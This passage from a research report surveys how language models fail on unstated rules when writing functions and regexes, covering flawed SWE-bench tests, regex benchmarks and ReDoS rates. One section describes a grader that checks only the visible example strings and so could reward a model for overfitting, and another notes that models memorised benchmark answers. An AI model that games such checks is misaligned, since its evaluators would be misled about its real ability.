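        return []
```

The remaining lines divide the total by n, round down, and hand out the leftover cents one at a time, starting with the first person. For 10 cents and three people, the draft correctly returns 4, 3 and 3. The rules require an error if n is below 1. The draft checks for this case, but `split(10, 0)` returns an empty list instead of an error.

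More often, the check is missing. A draft of `paginate`, which returns one page of a list, calculates the page's start and end positions and returns the items between them without checking the page number. Python counts negative positions from the end of a list, so asking for page −1 of `[1, 2, 3]`, with two items per page, returns `[1]`.

### What these rates measure

Haeri and Ghelichi deliberately left rules out of their requests to study this kind of error, so the high rates don't mean that most generated functions are faulty. They describe the tasks as a controlled experiment, not a ranking of models.

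The choice of tasks also almost completely determined the overall failure rate of 62.5%. In the core set, all six drafts failed for five of the eight tasks, and none failed for the other three. Because drafts for the same task always had the same result, the sample is statistically closer to eight observations than to 48. Two more tasks of the easy type would have lowered the rate to 50%, and two more of the hard type would have raised it to 70%.

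The three tasks with no failures are comparing version numbers, merging intervals, and finding a median. The median function must raise an error for an empty list, a rule that seems similar to those other drafts broke. Some drafts probably satisfied it without checking for an empty list, because a typical median function looks up the middle element, and in Python that lookup raises an error if the list is empty. Whether a missing check causes a failure can therefore depend on the programming language.

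The faults also differ in severity. When asked for a function that expands a range such as "2-5" into a list, Opus 4.8 wrote a careful draft that rejects reversed ranges, but Haeri and Ghelichi object that "1-2-3", an empty string and "-3-5" crash with an obscure message from Python's number conversion. Such a crash still rejects the input, so it is much less harmful than a wrong page of results, which the rest of the program will treat as correct.

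The drafts were also single attempts that nobody ran or revised before the count. The researchers turned off Gemini's extended reasoning and left the Claude models at their default setting. The companies have since released newer models. An agent that tests its work might do better, although it would still have to guess the missing rules.

The low rates also have limits. The 22 faulty drafts on HumanEval+ mostly contained ordinary logic errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, but the benchmark doesn't test invalid inputs. HumanEval has also been public since 2021, so the models may have learned some of its solutions. If the 45 logic drafts were independent, finding zero faults in them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. They came from only eight tasks, so the uncertainty is larger.

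The comparison suggests that models succeed much more often when requests are complete than when they are incomplete. Models of the same generation, working in the same quick way, almost always succeeded when the prompt fully described the behaviour.

### Whether breaking an unstated rule is an error

A programmer who receives a vague request still has to produce something that works. A function that silently returns the wrong data is just as much of a problem for the user when the request was short. Many of the omitted checks are routine professional practice. Anyone who writes a paging function, for example, should expect a caller to eventually pass it a bad page number.

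Some drafts even contradict the request. The `truncate` task is to shorten a text to a maximum length and end it with an ellipsis. One draft returns "hell…" when the text is "hello" and the maximum is 0, which is five characters too many. The parts returned by `split` should add up to the total, but the draft returns an empty list for a total of 10 cents.

These drafts are arguably not wrong, because many unstated rules settle a question that has several good answers. The rules for `format_duration` leave out units with a value of zero, so 3,600 seconds must become "1h". A draft that writes "1h 0m 0s" fails, though plenty of programmers would prefer it. Similarly, CSS, NumPy and C++ all treat swapped limits in `clamp` differently. A grader who marks such a draft as faulty is measuring whether the model made the same arbitrary choice as the person who wrote the rules.

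A reasonable compromise is to count a draft as wrong if its result contradicts the request or if no plausible user could want it. By that standard, the drafts of `truncate` and `split` are wrong, and so is a paging function that returns an item for page −1. The result "1h 0m 0s" comes from a gap in the request and doesn't count as an error. The published rates include both errors and gaps, so the error rate on the core tasks would be lower than 62.5% by this standard, but we can't calculate how much lower from the totals.

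For email validators, the same standard would excuse a pattern that rejects quoted local parts, but not one that rejects plus signs or apostrophes.

### When the prompt contains the rules

Experiments that gave models more of the rules found fewer failures, but still found some. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, 72 participants used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two Python functions, either suggesting meeting times or checking whether resources could satisfy a set of requests. One group wrote prompts however they liked. Another first filled in a short template with the goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria, and a third filled in the long template described earlier, which also asks for edge cases. The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program.

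Compared with free prompting, the short template reduced failures by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%. Violations of properties that must hold in every valid run fell by 66.1%, and failures due to unsupported assumptions fell by 59.5%. Structuring the prompt therefore helped much less than including the actual rules. Participants who didn't write the rules down overestimated their programs' correctness by about 23 percentage points.

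About half of the failures remained even with the long template. The participants had to think of the rules themselves, so some of these failures probably involve rules that nobody wrote down. In others, the model may have been given the rule and not followed it. *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) separates these two causes more clearly, because the researchers supplied clear requirements for four small games and tested each requirement. DeepSeek-V3 met all 19 requirements for Arkanoid in three of five runs. For Snake, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o failed the same number of requirements in every run, including some about timed events. GPT-4o met an average of 72.5% of the requirements for the card game Scopa. Some failures occurred where several related rules belonged in the same function and the model implemented only some of them.

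Models newer than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are better at following written rules, but two studies from 2026 still found mistakes. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on applying rules with exceptions, for example to decide whether an insurance policy covers a claim. On 20 deliberately difficult cases, Claude Opus 4.7 made two mistakes, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made one each. Some earlier results did not recur with the same prompts six weeks later, so these small differences between models mean little.

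*Statistically Indistinguishable, Operationally Distinct* (2026) describes a harder test. GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6 received the full source code of a database's rules and had to judge whether states of the data were legal. Kimi-K2.6 accepted only two of the 42 legal states for which it gave an answer. A model also wrote checks for the same rules, but they were incomplete and caught none of 17 errors in how values had changed. Ordinary software that applied the rules mechanically got everything right.

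Neither study tested ordinary programming, but both tasks resemble validation, and the errors in both leaned toward false rejections. Kimi-K2.6 rejected valid data, and in the first round of *Confidently Wrong* no model approved an applicant or claim that it should have refused. False rejections are also more common than false acceptances among the regex bugs that developers fixed by hand.

#### Naming a standard

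Naming a standard that contains the rules is quicker than writing them all out, and two results suggest that it can prevent errors. Haeri and Ghelichi asked models to rewrite functions from Python's standard library. Their first request named the function, and the models reproduced it almost perfectly, which left nothing to study. They then described the behaviour under a neutral name, and 15 of 32 drafts were faulty. In the version-number task, which follows the published standard SemVer 2.0.0, all six drafts were correct even though the standard has fairly intricate rules about pre-releases.

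Naming the format in a request doesn't always prevent failure. Every draft failed for three of the tasks based on standards or conventions, including parsing IPv4 addresses and checking ISBN-10 numbers, which are hard to request without naming the format. Models may do better on standard library functions because each has one well-known implementation that they can reproduce from training, whereas many IPv4 parsers are in circulation and they differ on details such as leading zeros.

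Email addresses seem more like IPv4 addresses in this respect, because many conflicting patterns are in circulation. A prompt that names RFC 5321 might produce a better validator, but the model may still use one of the common patterns. Naming the HTML rule is safer because the HTML standard includes the exact regex.

### Tests that are too weak or too strict

Disagreement over unstated rules has also damaged the best-known benchmark for coding agents. Each SWE-bench task gives an agent a GitHub issue and the repository as it was before the developers fixed it. The agent must write a change, called a *patch*, that passes hidden tests from the original fix. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to remove unfair ones.

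Some of the benchmark's tests are too weak to catch wrong patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed, so a patch can break something elsewhere and still pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then write new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that the benchmark had accepted from 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

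In one task, the agent had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Python accepts only text there, so a password stored as a number causes a crash unless the code converts it first. The original test used only the password "secret", and 25 patches passed without the conversion. The issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, but the need to convert them follows from how Python works, and a developer could have looked it up.

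Stronger tests can easily become unfair by requiring particular details of the original fix. The SWE-ABS researchers found this problem in their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks and had to revise or remove those tests, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). The figure of 2,184 comes from the corrected tests, but it still depends on the researchers' judgement of what a correct patch must do.

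Other tests were too strict from the start. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which is not named in the issue, so any patch that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that was missing from the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

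OpenAI picked tasks that were difficult for its model, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. But OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. One task involves the same newline error as the Python email pattern. Django, a popular web framework, checked usernames with `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which accepts a name followed by a newline, and the fix replaced the `$` with `\Z`. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the task description and the corrected regex when given only the task's number and a request for its text. A model that passes this task may therefore have memorized the edge case in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now marks its *SWE-bench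 Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, for less than five months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8. In February, OpenAI had called tests that check undescribed behaviour "wide tests", but in July it called the same flaw "underspecified prompts". Such a mismatch can be classed as a fault in the test or in the prompt, depending on which seems easier to fix.

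To find tests that were too strict, Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, gave two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, a question about each task. They asked whether the tests would accept every correct fix by a competent developer who knew only what the agent had been told. Both models answered no for 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. In one such task, the agent is told that a date field should not crash when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the exact text "0-0-0", although returning the user's input would also prevent the crash.

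To check these verdicts, Aggarwal and Hu had Opus 5.5 loosen the suspect tests, then reran 2,186 failed patches from 30 leading submissions. This time 61% passed. Loosening any test makes it reject less, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had objected to, and 29% passed. Strict tests therefore explain a good part of the failures, but some of the 61% are probably wrong patches that got through. Counting that whole 61% as correct would raise each submission's score by 6.6 to 12 percentage points.

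Weak tests inflated the top agent's score by 16.6 points, and strict tests may have lowered scores by up to 12. The two studies used different corrections, so their figures can't simply be added. But an agent's published score could be wrong by more than 10 points in either direction, which is more than the gap between most leading agents.

The question Aggarwal and Hu asked the judges would also work for sorting the drafts from Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment. A competent developer could easily write "1h 0m 0s", so a test that rejects it is too strict, but returning five characters when the limit is zero is a real error because no competent developer would do it.

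### Why models leave edges out

The best-supported explanation for these failures is that prompts leave out information, including arbitrary rules that no model can reliably guess. Failures were rare when the prompt fully described the behaviour, common when it didn't, and nearly absent when it named a familiar library function. In the experiment with 72 participants, writing the rules down cut failures almost in half.

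But models also omit rules they could have worked out. Haeri and Ghelichi gave Sonnet 4.6 the short requests and asked it to list the rules for each task. For Roman numerals, all five of its rules were about valid input. For `clamp`, it added a harmless rule about equal limits but none about swapped limits. When the researchers asked it to put error conditions first, its rules covered the missing checks. Asking for edge cases also produced some false rules, such as one that Roman numerals must be in capitals.

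Models seem to focus on what is visible in the text they are given. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) found this pattern in tests that models wrote for existing functions. The tests covered about 93% of the relevant boundary cases for true/false values, which are easy to infer from the code. They covered only 39% for empty inputs, 35% for missing values and 24% for negative numbers, which the code often doesn't mention. These figures are for tests rather than programs, but a model that rarely tests an empty list is also unlikely to write code that checks for one.

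Language models may miss edge cases because they learn from human code that misses them too. Liu and colleagues found 18 defective reference solutions in HumanEval, all written by people, and five of the solutions failed on inputs such as an empty list or string. People also wrote the faulty username pattern in Django. However, none of these studies traced a particular omission to training data.

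Haste is a weaker explanation. If models failed because they worked too fast, rereading their code should help. Haeri and Ghelichi asked each model to reread and revise its own draft without any tests. Sonnet 4.6 improved from 38% to 50% correct, Opus 4.8 stayed at 54%, and Haiku 4.5 fell from 38% to 25% because it broke three correct functions and repaired none. Rereading adds no information about the missing rules. The experiment doesn't settle whether longer reasoning before the first draft could help.

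The wording of the prompt matters for some models. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, combined three additions to HumanEval+ prompts: a required output format, a role for the model to play, and a statement of urgency. They measured how far each combination departed from the sum of its separate effects:

I = Y − (Y₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃)

Here Y is the score with all three additions, Y₀ is the score with none, and each Δ is the effect of one addition alone. A negative I means that the combination scores lower than the sum of the separate effects would predict. The worst value was −12.2 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini, even though the prompt told the model to act as a senior developer with expertise in edge cases and asked for thorough, accurate work. The prompt also asked for the answer in JSON, a structured data format. The GPT-4.1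 models didn't have this weakness, and requiring a format improved the results of o3-mini, a reasoning model. The omissions in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment appeared with plain requests and models from three companies, so awkward wording can't be the main cause.

More detail in a prompt doesn't always help either. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) analysed 47 problems on which less precise wording consistently improved the results. But a less precisely worded prompt doesn't necessarily leave out rules, and even a short one can include the rule that matters.

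Users might hope that a model would at least reveal its uncertainty by giving different answers to a vague request. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3. They drew programs for the same request one at a time, and stopped as soon as two of them behaved differently on the test inputs. If k programs in a row behaved alike, they concluded that the model had settled on one interpretation. The number k comes from the formula

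k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where ε is the largest acceptable chance that the next program would differ, and δ is the acceptable risk of being wrong about that. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, k is 29.

The models settled on a single wrong interpretation for about 3% of the problems in HumanEval, over 10% in MBPP, a collection of simple Python tasks, and 32% in LiveCodeBench, which has harder problems. One MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest integer. When the researchers deliberately made the MBPP descriptions vaguer, the rate rose above 50%. The LiveCodeBench figure may include problems that the models interpreted correctly but couldn't solve, so it is weaker evidence of misreading.

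This fits the results for the core tasks in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, where the six drafts of each task either all failed or all passed. A user who gets the same behaviour from a second or third draft may conclude that the code is right, even if every draft leaves out the same rule.

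## Experiments on regular expressions written by models

Software can decide whether two classical regexes match exactly the same strings, which isn't possible for programs in general. Researchers can therefore compare a generated pattern with a reference pattern on every possible string. They can also grade it on a list of test strings, as they would a function, but the two methods often give very different scores.

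### Early models on RegExLib tasks

In *Re(gEx|DoS)Eval*, Siddiq, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from RegExLib, a website where users share patterns with a description and a few example strings. They started with 4,128 patterns and removed those that had missing or useless descriptions or failed their own examples, which left 1,001. They then wrote more test strings, raising the average from four per pattern to about 25, and removed the patterns that failed. This left 762, so almost a quarter of the human-written patterns that had passed their original examples failed the larger set of tests.

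The best of the four models they tested was GPT-3.5, which wrote ten patterns for each task. With descriptions that the researchers had rewritten for clarity and supplied with five example strings, it produced these results:

- 33.6% of its patterns passed every test string (pass@1), and pass@10 was 52.9%.
- For 18.8% of the tasks, at least one of the ten patterns was equivalent to the reference, meaning that it matched exactly the same strings.
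- 3.2% of the patterns were vulnerable to ReDoS, according to the more sensitive of two detectors.
- 11.7% weren't valid regexes at all.

A pattern can pass 25 strings and still differ from the reference on others. The difference isn't always a model error, because many descriptions leave rules out. One original description reads only "SQL date format tester." Siddiq and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pattern for IP addresses but means only IPv4, the older format. A pattern that accepts both IPv4 and IPv6 does what the user asked but isn't equivalent to the reference.

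The size of the gap is uncertain because some of the published figures contradict each other. According to the paper, 33.1% of GPT-3.5's patterns matched the reference character for character. Identical patterns are also equivalent, so at least 33.1% of the tasks should have had an equivalent pattern, but the published figure is 18.8%. The equivalence checker may have failed on many patterns. The count of identical patterns also looks doubtful. With the original descriptions, 33.9% of patterns were identical to the reference but only 33.4% passed the tests, even though every reference passes them.

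The clearer descriptions raised an older OpenAI model's score from 17.6% to 27.0% but made little difference to GPT-3.5's. Siddiq and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 had memorised some of RegExLib during training.

### A comparison with reuse and formal synthesis

Çakar and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in 2025. They collected 55,137 tasks, mostly from open-source Java, JavaScript and Python packages. To get realistic test strings, they modified each language's runtime to record the strings that a program's regexes checked while it ran. To limit the cost, they evaluated a sample of 11,042 tasks.

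The researchers tested nine models, from a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. Each task's prompt listed strings to match and strings to reject. The model had to return three patterns: a strict one, a loose one and a compromise. If a pattern failed, the researchers sent it back with the relevant strings, up to three times.

The researchers compared the models with two other approaches. *Reuse-by-example* searches a database of 334,716 existing patterns for ones that fit the example strings. The researchers excluded each task's own pattern from the search, although near-copies from other projects may have remained. *Formal synthesizers* build a pattern by algorithm. The best was RFixer, which starts with a pattern that matches everything and repairs it until it fits the examples.

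The table shows the best performer for each approach. In a full-match task, such as email validation, the pattern has to match a whole string, while in a partial-match task it has to find text inside a longer string.

| Method | Accuracy, full match | Similarity, full match | Accuracy, partial match | Similarity, partial match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 97.1% | 0.65 | 74.9% | 0.38 |
| Reuse-by-example | 98.1% | 0.57 | 65.1% | 0.42 |
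| RFixer | 88.0% | 0.46 | 55.9% | 0.53 |

*Accuracy* is the share of test strings that a pattern classifies correctly. *Similarity* compares a candidate with the pattern the developer originally wrote. A tool generates strings from each of the two patterns, including near misses. For the character class `[b-d]`, for example, it might try a and e as well as b and d. If R₁ is the developer's pattern and R₂ the candidate, then

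similarity = (S₁→₂ + S₂→₁) / 2

where S₁→₂ is the share of strings generated from R₁ on which both patterns give the same answer, and S₂→₁ is the same share for strings generated from R₂.

Suppose a developer checks the last part of a domain with `^[a-z]{2,4}$`, and a model returns `^[a-z]{2,3}$`. The test strings are "com", "org" and "io", which should match, and "c" and "c0m", which should not. The model's pattern gets all five right, so its accuracy is 100%, even though it rejects "info". The tool then generates a, ab, abc, abcd and abcde from the developer's pattern. The two patterns disagree only on abcd, so S₁→₂ is 4/5. The tool generates a, ab, abc and abcd from the model's pattern, and the two again disagree only on abcd, so S₂→₁ is 3/4. The similarity is (0.8 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.775.

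#### Why accuracy looks high

The pattern `^(com|org|io)$` would also score 100% on these test strings, because it lists the ones that should match. The models saw the strings they were graded on and could try again after a failure. The 97% therefore partly measures how well o3-mini fits visible examples.

The 97% for o3-mini is also an average over strings, so it doesn't mean that 97% of the patterns were right. A pattern that gets one of 13 strings wrong scores 92%, but it would count as a failure under pass@1. The rise from GPT-3.5's 34% to o3-mini's 97% therefore reflects easier grading as well as a better model.

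A training exercise in *Reasoning Core* (2025), a collection of automatically graded reasoning tasks, has the same weakness. The model must find a pattern that fits some strings and not others, and the grader checks only the strings in the prompt. In one example, all the strings to match consist of capital letters and backslashes, such as "RUYU". The hidden pattern accepts any run of characters from 9 to a in the ASCII table, which includes the @ sign as well as the capitals. A model that answers `[A-Z\\]+` gets every string right, even though its pattern rejects "@", which the hidden pattern accepts. Training on such exercises could reward models for ignoring whatever the examples leave out.

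#### Why similarity looks low

The similarity of 0.65 probably understates how well o3-mini did. It is an average over the strict, loose and intermediate candidates, and if these differ in what they match, at most one can be equivalent to the developer's pattern. Patterns that people had written for other projects scored only 0.57, even though they fitted the test strings about as well. Many reasonable patterns can fit the same few examples, whether a person or a model writes the patterns.

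The developer's pattern can also be wrong. One task was to recognise IPv4 loopback addresses, which a computer uses to refer to itself and which begin with 127. The developer's pattern accepts any one to three digits in each remaining position, so it matches the invalid address 127.999.999.999. The o3-mini candidate correctly restricts each number to the range 0 to 255, but this difference from the developer's pattern lowers its similarity score.

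Similarity and accuracy can even rank the methods in opposite order. On partial-match tasks, RFixer had the lowest accuracy and the highest similarity.

#### The email task

One task was email validation, with seven strings to match and six to reject. RFixer ran out of time. o3-mini wrote a pattern with several look-aheads, and the database search found a simpler existing pattern.

Six invalid strings are too few for a thorough test. Misplaced dots and hyphens can make an address invalid in five ways, and a missing @ sign, an overlong local part and an underscore in the domain bring the total to eight. Each fault needs its own test string, because rejecting an address with two faults shows only that the pattern catches at least one of them. The reference was also a problem, because it was a developer's regex rather than RFC 5321. A perfect similarity score would therefore mean that the candidate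 had reproduced any errors in that regex.

Çakar and colleagues recommend reusing existing patterns for most full-match tasks, because reuse is about as accurate as o3-mini and needs only an ordinary processor. This advice is doubtful for email, since many existing patterns reject addresses that contain plus signs or apostrophes. Reuse works better if the user supplies test strings with those characters.

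### Newer models and exact targets

Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*. They showed a model strings that a hidden regex accepts and strings that it rejects, then asked the model to propose a regex. The model succeeded only if its regex matched exactly the same strings as the hidden one.

In the basic version, the model received randomly chosen strings. In the other version, a program compared each proposal with the hidden pattern and returned *counterexamples*, strings on which the two disagreed. The program grouped similar counterexamples, so `S[0-9]#run` stood for ten strings. The model also had to explain its previous attempt and could repair proposals that didn't fit the strings it had seen.

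The table shows the success rates for patterns over the letters a, b and c. *Depth* is the number of repetitions nested inside each other. Pattern A, the common email regex examined earlier, has depth 1, and Pattern B has depth 2.

| Model | Strings provided | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | random | 38.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4, medium effort | counterexamples | 90.5% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
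| GPT-5.4, highest effort | random | 90.5% | 71.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | counterexamples | 100% | 95.2% | 85.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | random | 52.4% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | counterexamples | 100% | 85.7% | 76.2% |

Each figure comes from about 21 patterns, so one more success adds almost five percentage points, but the large differences are still clear. At depth 2, more reasoning raised GPT-5.4's success rate with random strings from 14.3% to 71.4%. The experiments on ordinary functions left open whether more reasoning before the first draft helps. It helped a great deal here, although the task was to infer a rule from evidence rather than guess an unstated one.

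Random strings may not contain enough information to identify the hidden pattern, so some failures may be bad luck. Counterexamples supply the missing information. The grouping also helped, raising gpt-oss-120B's success rate on the depth-2 patterns from 47.6% to 85.7%.

The program that produced the counterexamples already had the correct pattern to compare with, but a developer who wants an email validator usually doesn't. Liu, Sala and colleagues point out that test cases or known properties of the target could also provide counterexamples, but these can expose only errors somebody has thought to check for.

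### Converting, comparing and editing patterns

Other experiments test whether models can work out what a given pattern matches. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) gave models a regex or a description and had them write out an equivalent finite automaton, with all its states and transitions. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 84% to 90% of 90 problems from textbooks and course pages. On 180 new problems, GPT-5.1 solved about 21%, Grok about 59% and Gemini about 29%.

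All three models solved a familiar problem about strings of a's and b's, in which the third letter from the end must be an a. They all failed when the fourth letter from the end had to be an a instead and "bb" could not appear before any a. Gemini's automaton accepted "aaa", which is too short to have a fourth letter from the end.

Shelat and colleagues conclude that the models mainly reproduce solutions they have memorised, but the new problems were also harder. Seventy-four of the 180 were in the hardest group, typically with at least 13 states or five interacting rules, so the drop combines the effects of novelty and size. Some published percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 180, which makes the exact scores uncertain.

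The result is still relevant to validators, because an email rule combines several restrictions on the same string. Hints helped with the simpler problems, but for the difficult ones, GPT-5.1 still had no correct answer in 54% of cases after the researchers showed it counterexamples and then the exact location of the error.

#### Judging whether two patterns are equivalent

Jin, Hahn and Han (2025), in *RegexPSPACE*, asked eleven open models whether pairs of short regexes match the same strings. Half the pairs did, so random guessing would score 50%. Most models scored below 70%, and some often failed to give a usable answer. gpt-oss-20B scored highest, with 85% at low reasoning effort and 88% when the prompt included five solved examples.

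At high effort, the same model's score fell to 63% because it gave no usable answer for about a third of the pairs. About 96% of the answers it did give were correct, so the extra reasoning seems to have worked when the model finished within the token limit.

Models did worse at producing patterns than at judging them. When Jin and colleagues asked for the shortest regex equivalent to a given one, most models returned an equivalent regex of any length less than half the time. A model asked to simplify a long email regex may therefore change which addresses it accepts.

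In *NILE* (2026), a model either judges directly whether a description of a formal language is correct, or translates the description into a regex or another formal notation for an algorithm to check. Using an algorithm removes errors in checking, but the translation can still be wrong.

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, check translation with a round trip. The model describes a regex in English, and then, without seeing the original, writes a regex from its own description. Software checks whether the two patterns are equivalent. They estimate the chance that a wrong description goes unnoticed as

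(1 − p_I)(1 − p_A) p_H

where p_I is the chance of a correct description, p_A the chance of a correct translation back, and p_H the chance that a mistaken translation happens to restore the original pattern. If the first two are 0.9 and the last is 0.1, the result is 0.001.

This estimate may be too optimistic, because the same model makes both translations and its mistakes can cancel out. Suppose it describes `\w+` as "one or more letters", omitting digits and underscores, and then turns "one or more letters" back into `\w+`. The round trip succeeds, but the description would mislead a user.

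#### Editing patterns

Developers often ask models to change an existing pattern, as in the Keyhole session, where the user wanted to allow only certain domain endings. *Query4Regex* (Hahn and Han, 2026) tested such edits with 1,000 tasks. Each task gave the model one or more regexes and instructions to combine, repeat or negate them in one to three steps. Software then compared the model's answer with the correct result.

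Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, had the highest score, 29.2%. Its score fell from 35.3% for one step to 12.9% for three. Models sometimes skipped the last step or applied a repetition to the wrong part of the pattern. Instructions in a small formal language usually worked better than English, where a phrase such as "the result" can be ambiguous. The score of gpt-oss-120B rose from 16.4% to 28.3% with the formal version and five examples.

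These scores probably understate how well models handle everyday edits. The parser rejected more than half of every model's outputs as invalid patterns. Of the valid outputs from Phi-4-reasoning in its best setting, 63% were correct. Some tasks also required the complement of a pattern or the strings that two patterns both match, and classical regex notation has no symbol for either. The model must then construct a new pattern, which is much harder than adding an apostrophe to a character class.

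### How often generated patterns are open to ReDoS

Measured ReDoS rates depend heavily on the detector. In the RegExLib experiment, the detector ReScue flagged 0.2% of the GPT-3.5 patterns, while ReDoSHunter flagged 3.2% of the same patterns. The rate also varies between models. ReDoSHunter flagged 48% of the patterns from a small T5 model trained on an artificial dataset.

Siddiq, Zhang and Santos repeated the experiment in *Understanding Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS)* with 274,320 patterns from three models. They varied the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. For GPT-3.5 with the clearer descriptions, the chance that at least one of ten patterns was vulnerable rose from 2.6% at the lowest temperature to 14.4% at the highest. The chance for a single pattern rose only from 2.6% to 3.7%, so a high temperature mainly made the ten patterns differ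 more from each other.

With the clearer descriptions, 15,920 of GPT-3.5's patterns passed every functional test string. ReDoSHunter flagged 653 of these (4%) as vulnerable, which is no lower than the rate for all of GPT-3.5's patterns.

About four fifths of the faults found in GPT-3.5's patterns were polynomial, as were most of the vulnerabilities that developers had fixed in real software. With a quadratic fault, for example, doubling the length of the input makes the check take four times as long. Pattern B's exponential fault is far worse. An email validator can limit the damage from polynomial faults by rejecting anything over 254 octets before it applies the regex, but this doesn't help with Pattern B, which stalls on much shorter input.

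A flagged pattern isn't always dangerous. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) applied four detectors to the regexes in programs that ChatGPT had written for real users, and warns that its counts are probably too high. A program may never apply the pattern to input from strangers, or it may use a safe regex engine or a time limit. But *An Empirical Analysis of ReDoS Vulnerabilities and ReDoS Detection Tools* (2026), which tested detectors on over 3,000 patterns from real software, concludes that ReDoS vulnerabilities are easy to exploit and likely to be exploited. A public sign-up form takes input from strangers, so an email validator with a ReDoS vulnerability is at risk there unless it has a safe engine or a time limit.

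Users rarely ask for protection against ReDoS. Only two of the English conversations in the WildCode data mentioned it, and neither was about writing secure code. The rates for GPT-3.5 date from 2023 and may not apply to current models.

### Whether regexes are harder than ordinary code

GPT-3.5's pass rate of 34% seems low for such short programs, but regexes are likely to be difficult because one wrong character can change which strings a pattern accepts, and they have no variable names or intermediate steps to show what the author intended. The results on new automata and on editing suggest that models have trouble keeping track of several interacting rules.

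But regular expressions are also often graded more strictly than ordinary programs, because an equivalence check covers every possible string. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programs, fell when researchers added tests, and it might have fallen further if software could have compared each program with the reference on every input.

Tests of whether models can judge equivalence allow a rough comparison between regexes and ordinary code. *EquiBench* asked 17 models whether pairs of ordinary programs behave identically, using 2,400 pairs in four languages. The best model, o3-mini, was right 78.0% of the time, compared with the 85% to 88% that gpt-oss-20B achieved on regexes. These results give no sign that regexes are harder, but they don't prove that regexes are easier, because the models and the difficulty of the pairs differ.

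A fair test would have the same model write the same validator as a regex and as an ordinary function, and would run both on the same strings, but none of these experiments does that. The evidence so far fits better with regex failures being easier to show than with their being more frequent.

For email validation, the choice between a regex and ordinary code probably matters less than the rules the code enforces. A function that loops over the characters and allows only four punctuation marks before the @ sign would reject `o'brien@example.com` just as Pattern A does. ReDoS, however, comes from the way backtracking engines work, so a simple loop over the characters would avoid it.

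## How well tests find the errors

A test exposes an error only if its input triggers the error and its expected result is right. The first condition is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a share p of the inputs that a generator produces triggers a particular error. Each input misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of finding it is

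1 − (1 − p)^n

If p, the share of inputs that trigger an error, is 0.001, testing 100 inputs has a 9.5% chance of finding the error, and testing 1,000 has a 63% chance. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 inputs, or about 3/p for any small p. Tessl's *fast check testing*, a guide to the JavaScript testing library fast-check, describes runs of 100 cases. A run of that length has a 95% chance of finding an error only if at least 3% of inputs trigger it.

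The value of p depends on the generator as well as the program. The same error can have p = 0.5 with one generator and p = 0 with another. If p is 0, no number of inputs from that generator will find the error.

### Random strings and generated addresses

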